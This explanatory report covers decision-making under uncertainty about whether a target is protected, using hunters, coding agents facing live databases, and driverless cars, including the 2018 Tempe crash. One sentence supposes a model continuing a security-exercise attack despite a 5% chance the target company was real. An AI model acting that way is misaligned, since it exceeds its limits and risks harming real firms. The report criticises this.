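# How agents should act when unsure whether something is a person, a live system or otherwise protected

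## What the problem is and the words used for it

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot, a driverless car or a computer program that can run other programs. Agents often have to act before they know whether the thing in front of them is one they must not harm. An old example is a hunter who sees something move in a bush and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a person.

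*Living a Christian Life*, a handbook of Catholic moral theology, says that a hunter who is unsure whether something is an animal or a child should assume it is a child. A note credits the rule to Alphonsus de Liguori and describes the examples as based on his, so the hunter example probably dates from the eighteenth century. Żuradzki (2016), in *Meta-Reasoning in Making Moral Decisions under Normative Uncertainty*, quotes a modern version in which the hunter must not shoot until he has established that the thing is a deer. This advice is slightly different, because a duty to establish the facts requires the hunter to go and look, whereas a hunter who only has to assume it is a child can walk away still in doubt.

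The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Moments of Choice* names "the victim is mistaken for game" as the prime factor in most turkey-hunting accidents, and recommends passing up any shot the hunter is unsure of. The advice is easy to follow because a hunter who holds fire loses very little. Żuradzki contrasts the hunter with a soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approach despite signs to stop. The people inside may be civilians or attackers, and a soldier who waits to find out may die.

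Machines now face the same problem in several forms, including three that have gone wrong in practice. A car's sensors detect a shape at the roadside that could be a pedestrian or a bin bag. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs software, is about to delete a database that could be a leftover copy or hold a shop's current orders. A model in a security exercise attacks a company that its operator has described as simulated, but the web address may belong to a real firm.

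A language model by itself only produces text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a coding agent turns that text into action. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and a format for its inputs. To "call" a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. Other software carries out the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back as text. The model reads the result and either makes another request or finishes, so a long task is a loop of many such rounds.

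The model receives only the tool's description and the results that come back, so during a task it can learn about a database only through names, messages and returned records. A command that deletes a customer database may therefore look exactly like one that deletes a scratch copy. Requesting an action is also separate from carrying it out, so where the developer's own software runs the tool, that software can hold a request until someone has checked it.

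### The two mistakes

A protected category is a class of things an agent must not harm or alter without special permission. People are the obvious case. Another is the production system, or live system, which is a computer system that real users or customers depend on. Its usual counterpart is the staging environment, a copy where developers test changes before applying them to the production system.

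An agent that is unsure whether something is protected can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is treating a protected thing as unprotected, and a false alarm is treating an unprotected thing as protected.

| | The thing is protected | The thing is not protected |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent treats it as protected** | Correct restraint. The hunter holds fire and a person steps out; the coding agent leaves the customer database alone. | False alarm. The hunter holds fire and a deer runs off; the coding agent refuses to clear a scratch copy. |
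| **The agent treats it as unprotected** | Miss. The hunter shoots a person; the coding agent deletes the customer database. | Correct action. The hunter shoots a deer; the coding agent clears the scratch copy. |

Statisticians call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. In this report, the thing to detect is always the protected one, so shooting a person mistaken for a deer is a miss. Readers who think of the hunter as looking for deer may confuse the terms, because they would count the same mistake as a false alarm.

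Both terms describe what the agent does, regardless of what it believes. A hunter who is 95% sure a shape is a deer but holds fire has treated it as protected. If it was a deer, that is a false alarm, though holding fire may still have been the right choice. The two mistakes are seldom equally bad, and how much doubt an agent should tolerate before acting depends on how much worse one is than the other.

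Neither count means much alone. An agent that never does anything has no misses, and one that always goes ahead has no false alarms.

### Three kinds of doubt

The hunter's doubt is about a fact, and a better look would settle it, but looking can't settle every doubt. Catholic moralists made a similar distinction long ago. *Doubt, Moral*, an encyclopedia article, separates doubt of fact, about whether someone did a particular thing, from doubt of law, about whether a law exists or how far it reaches. Its example of doubt of law is whether 55 minutes is enough if the rule for fasting before Communion is one hour. For machines, it helps to divide doubt of law further, into vagueness about what a category covers and doubt about permission, because the remedies differ.

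An agent has **doubt about the facts** when a question has an answer that it doesn't know, such as whether a shape is a person or whether customers' orders pass through a database. The remedy is to gather evidence, for example by using a second sensor, moving closer, running a harmless query or asking somebody who knows.

The category "production" is vague enough that an agent can know the relevant facts about a system and still be unsure whether it belongs. Suppose a developer copies a customer database into a test system, and the agent knows this and knows that no customer's service depends on the copy. Fordham University's *Limitations on Production Data on Non-Production Environments Policy* defines a non-production environment as one that allows testing without affecting the university's operations, and production data as "live and operational information". By these definitions, the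 copy is production data in a non-production environment. Such mixtures are not unusual. The US tax agency, the IRS, lists tests that need real tax returns because building a realistic dummy set is not feasible, and warns that test systems often have weaker security than production systems.

The agent already has all the facts about the copy, so another query won't settle what to call it. Somebody has to make a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) contain one that keeps data from production environments out of other environments unless those are at least as secure. It specifies how to treat the data but leaves the word "production" vague. This is often the better approach, because whether the copy should count as production can depend on what the agent is about to do with it. Deleting it may inconvenience a few developers, while publishing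 it would expose every customer in it.

An agent that mistakes vagueness for missing evidence may wait forever. Żuradzki describes this happening when Catholic writers apply the hunter's rule to early human embryos. The hunter has to wait only until he can see what is in the trees. But no observation can settle whether an embryo has the moral status of a person, so on that argument the duty to hold off never ends.

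**Doubt about permission** arises when the agent knows that a thing is protected but not whether it may touch it. Protected things can be altered with permission, as engineers do with production systems every day. Aleteia (2020), a Catholic news outlet, gives the hunting version, borrowed from the Jesuit philosopher Austin Fagothey. A man sees what he knows to be a deer on his own farm, but does not know whether the game laws forbid him to shoot it. Looking more closely at the deer won't settle the question, so he has to look up the law or ask a warden.

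For computer systems, the remedy is to get authorisation. If a coding agent already knows that a database is live, running more queries will not tell it whether anyone wants the database changed. The US standards body NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls for organisations. Under one of these, an organisation lists the people and firms allowed to do maintenance and checks that anyone working unescorted has the necessary access rights. A stricter, optional control requires designated staff to approve each remote maintenance session.

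The remedies also have opposite defaults. Aleteia gives the traditional principle for Fagothey's farmer as "A doubtful law does not bind", which leaves a person free to act when it remains doubtful whether a duty exists. Under NIST's approval control, no session starts without approval. The NIST default is the one that fits protected categories, because they are defined as things an agent leaves alone unless it has special permission.

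The lenient principle is also risky if people extend it from doubts about laws to doubts about facts. Aleteia applies it to doubt about whether a law covers one's own case, so a careless hunter who doesn't know whether a person is in a bush could claim that the law against killing people only doubtfully applies to shooting at it. *Living a Christian Life* rules this out in a note, which says the principle applies to doubtful laws and never to uncertain facts.

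### Probabilities and calibration

Doubt about the facts can often take the form of a number. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example camera images into "person" and "not a person". It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists: a score of 0.6 counts as positive if the cut-off is 0.5 and as negative if it is 0.7. The verdict on the same image can therefore change with someone's view of which mistake to avoid.

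It is tempting to read 0.6 as a 60% chance. Klontzas and colleagues warn against this unless the classifier is well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with a weather forecast: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols, let p(x) be the stated probability for case x, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration means that

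E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that the predictor ever gives. For a person detector, gather all the shapes that it scored at 0.02. If the detector is calibrated, about two in every hundred of them are people.

Calibration is a useful but limited guarantee. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration also holds only on average over all cases. Their example is a disease predictor that works for patients in general but fails for those with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure. A pedestrian detector could fail in the same way for people in wheelchairs. Two calibrated forecasters can also give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day without either being wrong, because they group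 the days differently. The probability depends on the agent's evidence, so it can change when the agent looks again even if the thing itself has not changed.

A coding agent usually has no separate classifier for live databases. Any estimate it makes of whether a database is live is implicit in the text it produces, unless someone asks it for a figure. That figure also needs to be checked against outcomes.

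### Why accuracy misleads when protected things are rare

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. When people are rare, it can rank a detector that misses all of them above one that finds them all. If 10 of 10,000 objects are people, a detector that never reports a person is right about the other 9,990, so it is 99.9% accurate. A detector that finds all ten people but also raises 100 false alarms is right about 9,900 objects, so it is 99.0% accurate.

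*SECURE-AI* (2026) reports on a program that detects coughs. It was 97.2% accurate on a standard collection of everyday sounds, but coughs made up only 2% of the recordings, so a program that never reported a cough would have been 98% accurate.

The cure is to count the two mistakes separately. Sensitivity is the share of protected things that the detector finds, so a low value means many misses. Specificity is the share of unprotected things that it correctly passes over, so a low value means many false alarms. Neither figure changes merely because protected things become rarer. Precision does: it is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. If protected things make up a fraction r of everything the detector meets, then

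precision = (r × sensitivity) / (r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)).

When r is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator, so even a good detector's reports are mostly false. The detector that found all ten people was right in only 10 of its 110 reports, about 9%.

Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a program, approved in Europe and the United States, that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity is 94% and its specificity is 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, 10,000 scans would include 300 with clots. The program would flag 282 of these, but also 485 of the 9,700 scans without clots. That means 63% of its flags would be false alarms, even though its accuracy would be about 95%. If half the scans showed clots, about 95% of its flags would be correct. Klontzas and colleagues say studies for regulatory approval commonly use roughly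 this half-and-half mix because it keeps the number of patients manageable. Testing a coding agent on equal numbers of live and scratch databases would similarly overstate how often it is right when it flags a database as live, if nearly all the databases in its daily work were scratch copies.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to miss real events. According to *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), false alarms waste time and money, overload staff, reduce trust and eventually cause "alarm fatigue", in which people ignore true warnings along with false ones. Many false alarms may come from inputs unlike those the detector has processed before. In a second set of recordings, about half of the cough program's detections were wrong, and *SECURE-AI* attributes most of these errors to unfamiliar sounds and relatively few to confusion between coughs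 and other breathing noises.

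## What each mistake costs and when acting is justified

The hunter faces an asymmetric loss, meaning that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A short calculation based on how much worse it is gives the most doubt an agent can accept and still act.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the thing is protected. Suppose that acting gains B if the thing is unprotected and does harm H if it is protected, while holding back changes nothing. The expected value of acting is then

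(1 − p)B − pH = B − p(B + H).

Holding back is worth 0, so acting is the better choice only when

p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the highest probability of protection at which acting still has the lower expected cost.

| Harm from a miss | Action threshold | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| H = 10B | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| H = 1,000B | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| H = 100,000B | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |

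By the same rule, an agent that acts when the probability of protection is p is behaving as if H were less than (1 − p)/p times B. When p is 5%, that ratio is 19, so a hunter who shoots when 95% sure the target is a deer is treating a human life as worth less than 19 deer. A model that kept attacking in a security exercise after putting the chance of a real target at 5% was likewise behaving as if harming a real company were less than 19 times as bad as stopping the exercise.

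The rule comes from cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table of costs. Write C(i, j) for the cost of treating a thing as class i when it really belongs to class j, with 1 for protected and 0 for unprotected. The agent should treat the thing as protected once p reaches

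p* = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / [C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)].

Holding back has no cost in either case, so C(1,0) and C(1,1) are both 0. C(0,1) is H, and C(0,0) is −B because a gain of B is a cost of −B. Substituting these values gives B/(B + H) again.

An agent that follows the rule will often act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a medical example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a skin complaint. One will relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, each of these two drugs is worth 0 on average and the safe drug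 is worth 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe the safe drug, even though one of the others is certain to be better.

All of this assumes that the agent can only go ahead or hold off. If it can also easily ask somebody, it should go ahead without asking only when the probability that the thing is protected is even lower.

### Putting figures on B and H

Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from the agent's position before it decides, because it is easy to count the same thing twice. If a developer credits a coding agent with B for clearing a scratch copy and also penalizes it B for failing to clear one, the formula gives 2B/(2B + H), which is nearly double the correct threshold when H is much larger than B.

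Elkan found a related mistake in a published set of German loan data. Its cost table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, but nothing to refusing someone who would have defaulted. The two refusals should cost the same, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whichever kind of applicant it turned away. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is a one-in-six chance of default with either table, but it does distort the totals. If one bank has one customer for each of the four outcomes in the table and another has four customers who all repay, their results differ by 8, but the published table makes the difference 6. Anyone comparing two agents by their total costs could make the same error.

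The threshold also has to change with the action. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. If it refuses, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 from annoying the customer if it was legitimate. The bank should therefore approve a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 23%, but a $10,000 payment only if it is below about 2%.

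The same holds for a database. Suppose that clearing a scratch copy saves $20 and that deleting the live database would cost $200,000. Deletion is then justified only if the chance that the database is live is below about 0.01%. If a tested backup cuts the damage to $2,000, that threshold rises to about 1%. The agent can accept a hundred times as much doubt without learning anything more about the database, because the deletion can now be reversed.

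Overstating H also does harm. Suppose an agent's designer sets H at 100,000B when the real figure is 1,000B. Given 1,000 databases that each have a 0.01% chance of being live, the agent clears none of them and gives up an expected gain of about 900B. Nobody will file an incident report about this loss, but it is nearly as large as the harm from one miss.

Telling a language model the penalties for mistakes does not reliably make it follow the rule. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites earlier work in which stated penalties left models' willingness to abstain almost unchanged, or moved it in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Derner instead had separate software estimate the probabilities and apply a table of penalties to robot instructions. On household instructions, the average loss was 0.28 per item, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a prompt that stated the penalties.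 The gain was less consistent in new settings, where the software's loss was significantly lower in about half the comparisons and never significantly higher.

### What repetition does

A risk that looks negligible for one action may not be negligible for a thousand. Suppose each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being a miss. The chance of getting through 1,000 actions without a miss is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the agent would need a risk of about 0.001% per action, a hundred times lower.

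Repeating the action does not by itself change the threshold. If H is 1,000B and each action has a 0.05% chance of being a miss, the agent has a 39% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 actions, but its average net gain is still about 500B. Repetition matters more when a single miss would end the work, for instance by bankrupting the company. H then has to include everything the agent would have gained afterwards.

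Errors are often not independent. A coding agent that assumes every database with "test" in its name is a scratch copy would repeat that mistake many times at a company that sells medical tests. In the extreme case, a single shared cause decides all 1,000 outcomes, so there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 misses and otherwise there are none. If the actions instead fall into ten groups of 100, and the actions in each group succeed or fail together, the chance of any miss is about 1%, and each failed group adds 100 misses. The expected number of misses is one in every case.

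Correlation therefore makes a clean record more likely but less informative. Correlated misses are also more dangerous than independent ones when damage grows faster than the number of misses, since a firm that could survive losing one database may not survive losing a hundred on the same day.

### When the probability is wrong

The threshold's usefulness depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. The expected value of acting is B − p(B + H), so an error of one percentage point in p changes it by 0.01 × (B + H). The change is 0.11B when H is 10B, about 10B when H is 1,000B, and about 1,000B when H is 100,000B.

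Suppose H is 1,000B and an agent estimates p at 0.05% when it is really 1.05%. The agent expects to gain about 0.5B by acting but loses about 9.5B on average. If H were 10B, the same error would do no harm, because both figures are well below the 9.1% threshold. It also doesn't matter much if an agent estimates p at 30% when it is really 40%, since it should hold back in either case. Errors are dangerous when they move an estimate across the threshold, and when the threshold is very low, a very small error can do that.

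One common source of error is that protected things turn up more or less often than they did in the training data. Elkan's correction for this is simplest to state in odds, meaning p divided by 1 − p. It multiplies the classifier's odds by the odds of protection in the new setting and divides by the odds in the training data. If the training data were half live databases and half scratch copies, a score of 0.5 means only a 1% chance that a database is live in a setting where one in 100 is. The correction assumes that live and scratch databases each look the same as they did in training, and that only the mix has changed.

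Some classifiers also tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan describes this in naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat each feature of a case as separate evidence. They still rank cases in roughly the right order, so Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by trying different values.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) found that the choice of confidence cut-off mattered much more than the method of measuring uncertainty. The paper's model recognised human activities from video and was wrong 36.5% of the time. When it acted only on the 10% of predictions it was most confident in, the error rate fell to 19.9%. Swapping one uncertainty measure for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation with three possible manoeuvres, letting the robot act on more of its predictions raised the collision rate from 7.2%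 to 35.2%. Even on its most confident predictions, the activity-recognition model's error rate was far above a threshold of 0.1%, and meeting that threshold would require a better model or more evidence.

One way designers can guard against bad estimates is to compare the threshold with an **upper bound** on p instead of a best guess. If an agent has checked n similar cases and found none of them protected, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/n. (If the share were higher, a run of n unprotected cases would happen less than 5% of the time.) Getting the bound below the threshold takes 32 unprotected cases in a row when H is 10B, about 3,000 when H is 1,000B and about 300,000 when H is 100,000B. An agent that has checked 500 databases with a certain kind of name, and found none live, can only put the bound at 0.6%. If H is 1,000B, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the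 agent should still hold back.

The bound assumes that past cases are independent and resemble the next one. This is a serious restriction because estimates from one setting are often less accurate in another. Derner cites a finding that corrections fitted in one setting made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. With an unfamiliar kind of database, an agent using this method has no past cases to draw on, so it will hold back, often unnecessarily.

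A **worst-case rule** ignores probability and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Acting can lead to H and holding back cannot, so the agent holds back whenever it can't rule out protection. The rule is easy to apply, but an agent can almost never rule out protection, so it would almost always hold back and lose the benefits of acting. The rule also gives poor guidance to the soldier at the checkpoint, because both choices could end in deaths and it ignores that one disaster may be far more likely than the other. A milder version considers only the plausible values of p and assumes the worst of them. With only two actions, this is the same as using an upper bound on p.

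A designer can also **limit the miss rate** directly. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the designer sets the largest share of protected things that the agent may treat as unprotected, then chooses the rule with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within that limit. This requires neither a figure for H nor an estimate of how common protected things are, which is useful when both are in dispute.

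Even when the miss rate is limited, the number of misses grows with the number of people the detector encounters. At a miss rate of 1%, it will miss an average of 0.1 people out of ten and 50 out of 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% also takes 299 protected examples without a miss. The method therefore suits a pedestrian detector, which engineers can test on thousands of known people. For a coding agent deciding about one unfamiliar database, an upper bound on p is more useful.

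### Whether doubt about moral status counts

So far the doubt has been about facts. But an agent can know exactly what a thing is and still be unsure whether harming that kind of thing is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this moral doubt also gives the agent reason to hold back.

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, argues that people can be to blame for killing something when they know they are unsure of its moral status. In one example, a man named Douglas has thought hard about whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food, but he can't decide. He has plenty of other food he would enjoy, but he kills a pig because he likes the taste of pork. Guerrero holds that Douglas is to blame because he knew that he didn't know and had no substantial moral reason to kill it. He would be to blame even if pigs turned out to have no such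 status, much as we would blame someone who demolished a building without checking for people inside, even if it was empty.

Guerrero considers a version of the principle that works like the action threshold. If there is an even chance that pigs have moral status, and killing one that does is worth −100, Douglas may kill the pig only if doing so is worth more than 50. The threshold here is B/H, because Douglas gets his dinner either way. Guerrero prefers not to rely on such calculations, because people seldom have figures that precise. Instead, Douglas would need to believe that the moral reasons, taken together, clearly favoured killing the pig. This test is stricter than the formula about trivial gains, because the pleasure of eating pork does not normally count as a substantial moral reason.

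*Abortion and Moral Risk* (Moller, 2011) takes a more moderate position, that the risk of doing wrong is always a reason to hold back but other reasons can outweigh it. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be and what would be lost by holding back. It also depends on whether the agent is responsible for being in that position, and whether holding back has its own moral risk.

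In Moller's main example, the dean of a medical school must choose between two research plans. All ten members of an ethics committee approve plan B. Six also accept plan A, but the other four think it would be a moral catastrophe. The dean picks plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Moller thinks this choice is plainly wrong, and that anyone who agrees must accept that moral risk matters.

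Weatherson (2014) rejects that conclusion in *Running Risks Morally*, but accepts that factual risk matters. Carla, a cook, is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle holds sweetener but remembers that it might be arsenic, so she must not pour it into a cake for other people. Martha, however, is nearly certain that eating meat is permissible, and in the story she is right. Weatherson says she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak, and that her remaining doubt should not affect her choice.

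The argument is about Martha's motives. She has no doubts about what happens to the cow, and by assumption she is right about how much its interests count. Her only reason to choose tofu would be a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this a fetish, because good people care about particular things such as honesty or the welfare of their friends. He compares Martha to a man who would enjoy an evening of video games with friends more than a visit to an art gallery, but who suspects, without really believing it, that art contributes more to a good life. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse of him to go to the gallery for that reason alone.

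Weatherson also argues that the dean should listen to the four objectors if they know something about the effects of plan A that the dean doesn't, because the risk is then factual. If everyone agrees on the effects and the four merely hold a different moral theory, the dean can ignore them. This explains well why the example seems so persuasive, since it is hard to imagine four sensible people calling a plan catastrophic without suspecting that they know something. It is less convincing as a general answer, because Moller has another kind of evidence, the case of John Newton, a slave trader who later wrote against the trade. Newton had seen its cruelties for himself while he still took part in it, so his mistake was about morals, and it was as grave as any mistake about facts.

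Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, supports Weatherson's side on different grounds. She argues that if people should act on their moral doubts, then those who do terrible things because of a false moral view would be blameless, which they are not. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, replies to Weatherson that there is nothing wrong with caring about rightness as such, and adds that the quality of someone's motives doesn't settle what they should do. That second point seems especially strong for machines, since programming a robot to be careful around animals doesn't give it an unhealthy obsession with morality.

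Guerrero's argument can be read as a warning against the risk of showing a particular vice, such as cowardice, and Weatherson no longer claims to have a general answer to arguments of that kind. The two also agree on most of the cases that matter here. A hunter looking at a bush and a coding agent looking at a database are both in Carla's position. Weatherson and Guerrero disagree only when the facts are known and someone must still decide whether pigs, for example, count as protected. For a machine, its designers usually make that decision.

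### If no risk to a person were acceptable

A ban on any risk to human life, whatever the gain, would forbid nearly everything, because every car journey could kill somebody, and so could a delivery robot on a pavement. Some people would say that no gain can justify such a risk. In the formula, this means that H grows without limit and the threshold falls to zero.

Guerrero tests his own view against this problem with a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Drive". It seems to make most driving blameworthy, because nobody knows that a journey will be harmless. One of his answers is to apply the principle only to people who are less than, say, 80% confident that they will cause no harm. That figure is far too low for risks to life, and the threshold should depend on the harm instead of being fixed. A driver who was 99% sure of hitting nobody on each trip would be exempt from the principle,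 but would have about a 63% chance of hitting somebody within 100 trips.

A ban also fails when every option is risky because, as Moller points out, the agent would then violate it whatever it did. A driverless car that brakes hard for a shape it can't identify may be hit from behind, and a coding agent that leaves a faulty process running may harm the customers it was trying to protect.

One reply is to ignore risks below a fixed level, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death. This allows ordinary activities, but a fleet that takes a million such risks has a 63% chance of killing at least one person. The limit therefore has to apply to the fleet's total risk. Keeping the chance of any death below 1% over a million actions would require an average risk of about one in 100 million per action. Somebody must also decide whose actions to add together, which is difficult when thousands of owners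 run copies of the same program.

Another reply is proportionality, which allows a risk if the gain is large enough to justify it. An ambulance, for example, may drive faster than a pizza van. The threshold B/(B + H) is one version of this idea. Its well-known weakness is that enough small conveniences can add up to more than a life, even when the person at risk receives none of them, like a pedestrian endangered by the delivery of someone else's pizza. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits, both in law and in ordinary moral thinking. Guerrero's demand for a substantial moral reason has a similar effect.

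A designer can combine the two replies by capping the total risk that a fleet may impose on any one person, so that many small benefits cannot justify a large risk to somebody who shares in none of them. Below the cap, the agent still weighs gains against harms, so it does not take a risk merely because the cap allows it. An emergency service would need a higher cap than a pizza company.

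## Telling whether a shape is a person

To apply the action threshold, a vehicle's braking software needs the probability that the shape ahead is a person. It often gets something less precise, because several programs process the sensor data first and each can drop information about how uncertain the result is.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A self-driving car typically carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser light. A detector searches each camera image, draws a box around everything that might be a person and gives each box a score. Software then discards every box that scores below a cut-off, so later programs cannot tell a person who scored slightly too low from empty road.

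*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. A small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% of the pedestrians when every box it drew counted as a detection. It missed 31.3% when boxes with a confidence score below 0.5 were discarded, and 62.0% when the cut-off was 0.75. The detector had drawn boxes around most of these missed people, but the cut-off removed them. A lower cut-off misses fewer people but lets through more false alarms.

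A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, which gives each object a speed and a direction. When a link breaks, the tracker treats the same person as a new object with no earlier positions, and it can't calculate a speed from a single position. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) found many such breaks when they filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. One video contained 35 true tracks, but every combination of detector and tracker produced more than 400. In another video, with 17 true tracks, the best combination produced 34.

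Software gives each object a label, such as "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "unknown". Suppose the evidence gives a 45% chance that an object is a bicycle and a 40% chance that it is a pedestrian. If the next program receives only the label "bicycle", it cannot take into account that a pedestrian was almost as likely.

The label can determine the path the software predicts for an object. A bicycle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it, while a pedestrian may walk across. The car brakes or steers away only if the predicted path crosses its own, so a wrong label can keep it from braking for something its sensors have tracked for several seconds.

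### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her until the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

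| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
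| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history and treated it as new. It also gave unknown objects no direction of travel, so it treated them as standing still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after it had consistently labelled the person a pedestrian. The NTSB thought Uber should have planned for such crossings, since its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had sometimes seen people cross there.

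Together, her successive positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software did not need to know what it was to avoid a collision. Labels help to estimate how bad a collision would be, since hitting a person is worse than hitting a bin bag, but a car should avoid vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians alike. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, so braking at less than 3 m/s², well short of an emergency stop, would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

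By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had finally determined that the "bicycle" was in the car's path. Avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed, and in such emergencies the software delayed braking for one second. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, was looking down.

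After the pause, the software would brake hard, up to its limit of 7 m/s², only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The four seconds lost to changing labels mattered more than the pause, because most of the useful time had gone before the pause began. The recorded speeds suggest that if the brakes had gone straight to their limit 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at roughly 17 mph. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that restriction the figure is roughly 35 mph.

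The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on and made its own software keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber also phased out the pause and let the software brake hard to soften a crash it could not prevent.

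### What a second of waiting costs

A car that travels at speed v, waits t seconds and then brakes steadily at a needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 15 m/s, or about 34 mph, and with 6 m/s² of braking, the second term is 225/12, or about 19 metres. Waiting one second adds another 15 metres, for a total of about 34.

Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. A car that brakes at once stops about 6 metres short. If it waits half a second, it hits the child at about 4 m/s, and if it waits a full second, at about 10 m/s, or 23 mph. If the child were 60 metres ahead, the car could wait a second to gather more evidence and still stop easily. The same doubt about a shape can therefore justify waiting at one distance and braking immediately at another.

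### Needless braking

Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable. Suppose a car checks the road ten times a second and each check has a 0.01% chance of reporting a person who isn't there. It would make 36,000 checks an hour and average 3.6 false alarms. Requiring three detections in a row would remove many of them, but it would also delay braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 metres.

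Braking hard unnecessarily can also hurt people. Suppose a second car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the second hits the first with a speed difference of about 9 m/s, or 20 mph. The second driver would have needed a gap of at least 22.5 metres to avoid the collision.

In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking would be expected to cause crashes like these, but drivers hit the car in front for many reasons, so the figure does not show that needless braking was to blame.

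The NTSB accepted that briefly pausing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, because false alarms are expected. It objected that Uber had combined the pause with a rule against braking hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and had also removed other safeguards.

A car can reduce the harm from both mistakes by braking gently while it is unsure. If it slows at 2 m/s² for the second it is unsure and then brakes hard, it stops in 28 metres instead of 34. It would still hit the child 25 metres ahead, but at about 6 m/s instead of 10. If the shape turns out not to be a person, the car has slowed by only 2 m/s, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will have come only about 2 metres closer.

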